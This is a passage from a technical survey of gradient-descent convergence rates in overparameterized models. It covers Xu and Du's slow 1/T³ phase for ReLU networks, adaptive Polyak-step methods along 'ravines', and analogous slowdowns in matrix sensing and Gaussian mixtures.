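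where c depends on m and ‖v‖. They compare the current weights with the zero-loss network in which neuron k equals (h_k/Σ_j h_j) v, where h_k is the component of b_k along v. The inner product of the gradient with the difference between the two sets of weights is at least L, and the length of that difference is at most of order L^(1/3). Dividing one by the other gives the bound. In the two-neuron example, the distance is √2 q and the loss is proportional to q³, so the exponent 1/3 cannot be improved.

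Each step then lowers the loss by at least order ηL^(4/3), so L^(−1/3) rises by at least order η per step, which gives the 1/T³ rate. According to Xu and Du, earlier work by Zhou, Ge and Jin compared the weights with an arbitrary zero-loss network at a fixed distance, which gave only ‖∇L‖ ≥ cL and a rate of 1/T. Wang and Ma's inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ V L² has the same form.

The larger gradient also limits how far the weights move. With the exponent 2/3, the distance argument used above for Mu and Klabjan's schedule limits the total movement in the third phase to order L^(1/3), where L is the loss at the start of that phase, whereas with the exponent 1 the bound grows without limit as the loss tends to zero. Xu and Du need the tighter bound because the curvature of this loss grows like ‖v‖/‖b_k‖ when a neuron shrinks. Their bound keeps every neuron's length between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m.

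### The lower bound and its exceptions

To prove that the third phase really is slow, Xu and Du measure how far apart the neurons are. Let z_k be the part of b_k perpendicular to v, and define

Z = Σ_(j<k) ‖z_j − z_k‖.

In the two-neuron example, Z is 2q. The proof shows that gradient flow reduces Z at a rate of at most order Z², so Z cannot fall faster than 1/t, and that the loss is at least of order Z³/(m⁵‖v‖), which gives the lower bound of order 1/t³. For a single neuron, Z is always zero, so the argument gives no lower bound.

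Z is also zero for some initializations with several neurons. If all the neurons start as positive multiples of v, they stay on that line and their sum converges exponentially to v. If they all start identical, they stay identical and behave like one neuron learning v/m with a learning rate m times as large. The lower bound therefore excludes any initialization in which some z_k is zero or all the z_k point in the same direction. In three or more dimensions, Gaussian initialization avoids both cases with probability 1.

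Gradient flow still slows down eventually if it starts close to an excluded case, because it increases the largest angle between two of the z_k whenever that angle is below 90 degrees. The constant K grows as the initial angle shrinks, so the guaranteed lower bound on the loss is smaller for such starts.

### How late the slow phase can begin

The constant γ allows the polynomial phase to begin very late. In the two-neuron example, when the neurons first add up to v, L^(−1/3) is about 1.33/q, and q is of the same order as the neurons' initial length if the steps are short enough. It takes a training time ηT of order 1/q to change L^(−1/3) noticeably.

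If each neuron starts with length 10⁻⁴, the difference in direction contributes only about 10⁻¹² to the loss, and the loss falls exponentially until it approaches that level. The loss reaches 10⁻⁹ at a training time of about 10. If the neurons instead add up to v while q is still 0.1, reaching 10⁻⁹ takes a further training time of about 1,165. With the initial length of 10⁻¹²⁷² that the theorem requires, the polynomial phase would begin at a loss near 10⁻³⁸¹⁶. The proven slowdown therefore concerns the limit of long training, and a smaller initial length can delay it until the loss is too small to matter in practice.

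*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with small initial weights. The target is a linear function, which two ReLU neurons pointing in opposite directions can represent exactly. Both layers are trained on one random example at a time from a fixed data set. For a target error ε, the initial |a_k|‖b_k‖ is of order ε⁴ and the learning rate is of order ε³, leaving out factors of the dimension and logarithms. Training takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps, so the total training time is only of order log(1/ε), in suitable units. By then every neuron lies within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of one of the two target directions. The theorem covers training only until the error reaches ε, so it does not describe any slow phase after that.

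### Differences from the classification theorem

Unlike in Wang and Ma's problem, the weights in Xu and Du's problem stay bounded, and the learning rate cannot simply rise as the loss falls. Each step multiplies the error r in the sum by about 1 − mη/2, so the error grows if η exceeds 4/m, which is 2 for two neurons. If η stays below 2 at every step, each step raises 1/q by at most about 1.3 once q is small, so the loss in the example cannot fall faster than order 1/T³.

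The slow phase also depends on averaging over a continuous distribution, because a Gaussian has some probability inside the wedges however thin they become. A random training set of size n has about 4qn/π inputs in the wedges, which is less than one once q is below π/(4n). If the wedges contain no training inputs and b_1 + b_2 = v, the training loss is exactly zero even though the neurons still point in different directions. For n = 1,000, the loss over the whole distribution is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when q = π/(4n).

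After the sorting in Theorem 5.2, neurons with the same output sign are either all active or all inactive on each training example, so the mechanism behind Xu and Du's lower bound does not arise.

### Long steps along the ravine

Three later papers show that a different choice of step sizes can remove this kind of slowdown. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, use Xu and Du's two-neuron problem as an example. They call the set where b_1 + b_2 = v a "ravine". The loss rises quadratically away from the ravine and only cubically along it.

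Their method occasionally takes a long step of size L/‖∇L‖², called the Polyak step size. On the ravine in the two-neuron example, this step size equals π/(6q), and each such step reduces q by a third and multiplies the loss by 8/27. Starting from q = 0.1, 17 such steps bring the loss below 10⁻¹², compared with 236,000 steps at η = 0.05.

This count assumes that b_1 + b_2 equals v exactly. At q = 0.001 the long step has size 524 and would multiply any error in the sum by more than 500. Davis and colleagues therefore take many short steps first, which shrink that error exponentially, and then one long step. Repeating this cycle gives a "nearly linear" rate, with accuracy ε requiring of order log²(1/ε) gradient evaluations. In their experiment with 100-dimensional inputs, each cycle had 100 steps of size 1.5. The loss fell almost exponentially, while constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone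 both converged more slowly than exponentially.

The guarantee is local, so it applies only when training is already close to a solution in which both neurons point along v and have lengths between ‖v‖/8 and 2‖v‖. Xu and Du's first two phases lead close to such a solution, so short steps followed by these cycles should give fast convergence from a random start. For this problem, Davis and colleagues prove the result only for two neurons.

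*A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) simplifies both the method and the proof for convex functions with a single minimiser and fourth-order growth. Its algorithm takes a long step whenever L/‖∇L‖^(4/3) exceeds a threshold. This rule does not carry over directly to the ReLU example, where L is of order q³ and the gradient is of order q², so the ratio falls like q^(1/3) and eventually stays below any fixed threshold. For cubic growth, the matching exponent would be 3/2 instead of 4/3.

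### The same slowdown in other models

The exponent 3 comes from the kink in the ReLU, which confines the error to a thin wedge. In smoother problems, the loss typically grows quartically along the flat direction, and the same calculation then gives a loss of order 1/T². *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reported such a power law for two-layer networks with more hidden units than the target and attributed it to "soft modes". Xu and Du give the observed rate as T⁻².

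Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, study the recovery of a symmetric low-rank matrix as a product XXᵀ. They prove that when X has more columns than the rank requires, the loss after T steps is at least of order 1/T². The redundant part of X behaves like a single number x whose square has to reach zero. The loss is proportional to x⁴, so x shrinks only like 1/√T and the loss like 1/T².

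Xiong and colleagues remove the slowdown by using two different factors, FGᵀ. In the one-number version, fg has to reach zero. Gradient flow keeps f² − g² constant and shrinks fg at a relative rate of f² + g². If f² − g² starts at some c > 0, this rate never drops below c, so fg converges to zero exponentially. When the initial weights are small, c is small, and the proven rate for the full problem is also slower.

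Fitting a mixture of Gaussians is another example. When two equally weighted components fit a single Gaussian, moving their centres apart by equal amounts leaves the overall mean unchanged, and the loss grows only as the fourth power of the distance moved. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, apply the cycle of short and long steps to such problems and recover a nearly exponential local rate when the component weights match. They conclude that slow convergence is "not an intrinsic challenge of overparameterization".

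Extra components slow training near the true mixture, but they can help it get there. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, study a standard gradient method for fitting mixtures of M well-separated Gaussians. The method finds the true mixture from a random start when it uses at least order M log M components, but it can fail with exactly M components when M is 3 or more.

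Much less is known when the target network has several neurons. In the two-neuron problem of Li and colleagues, both trained neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between the targets and approach a saddle. They must then separate, whereas Xu and Du's neurons have to merge. With extra neurons, training would have to separate some neurons and merge others. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) considers larger target networks learned with extra neurons, but trains only the neurons' lengths in the middle stage because the full dynamics are too hard to analyse.
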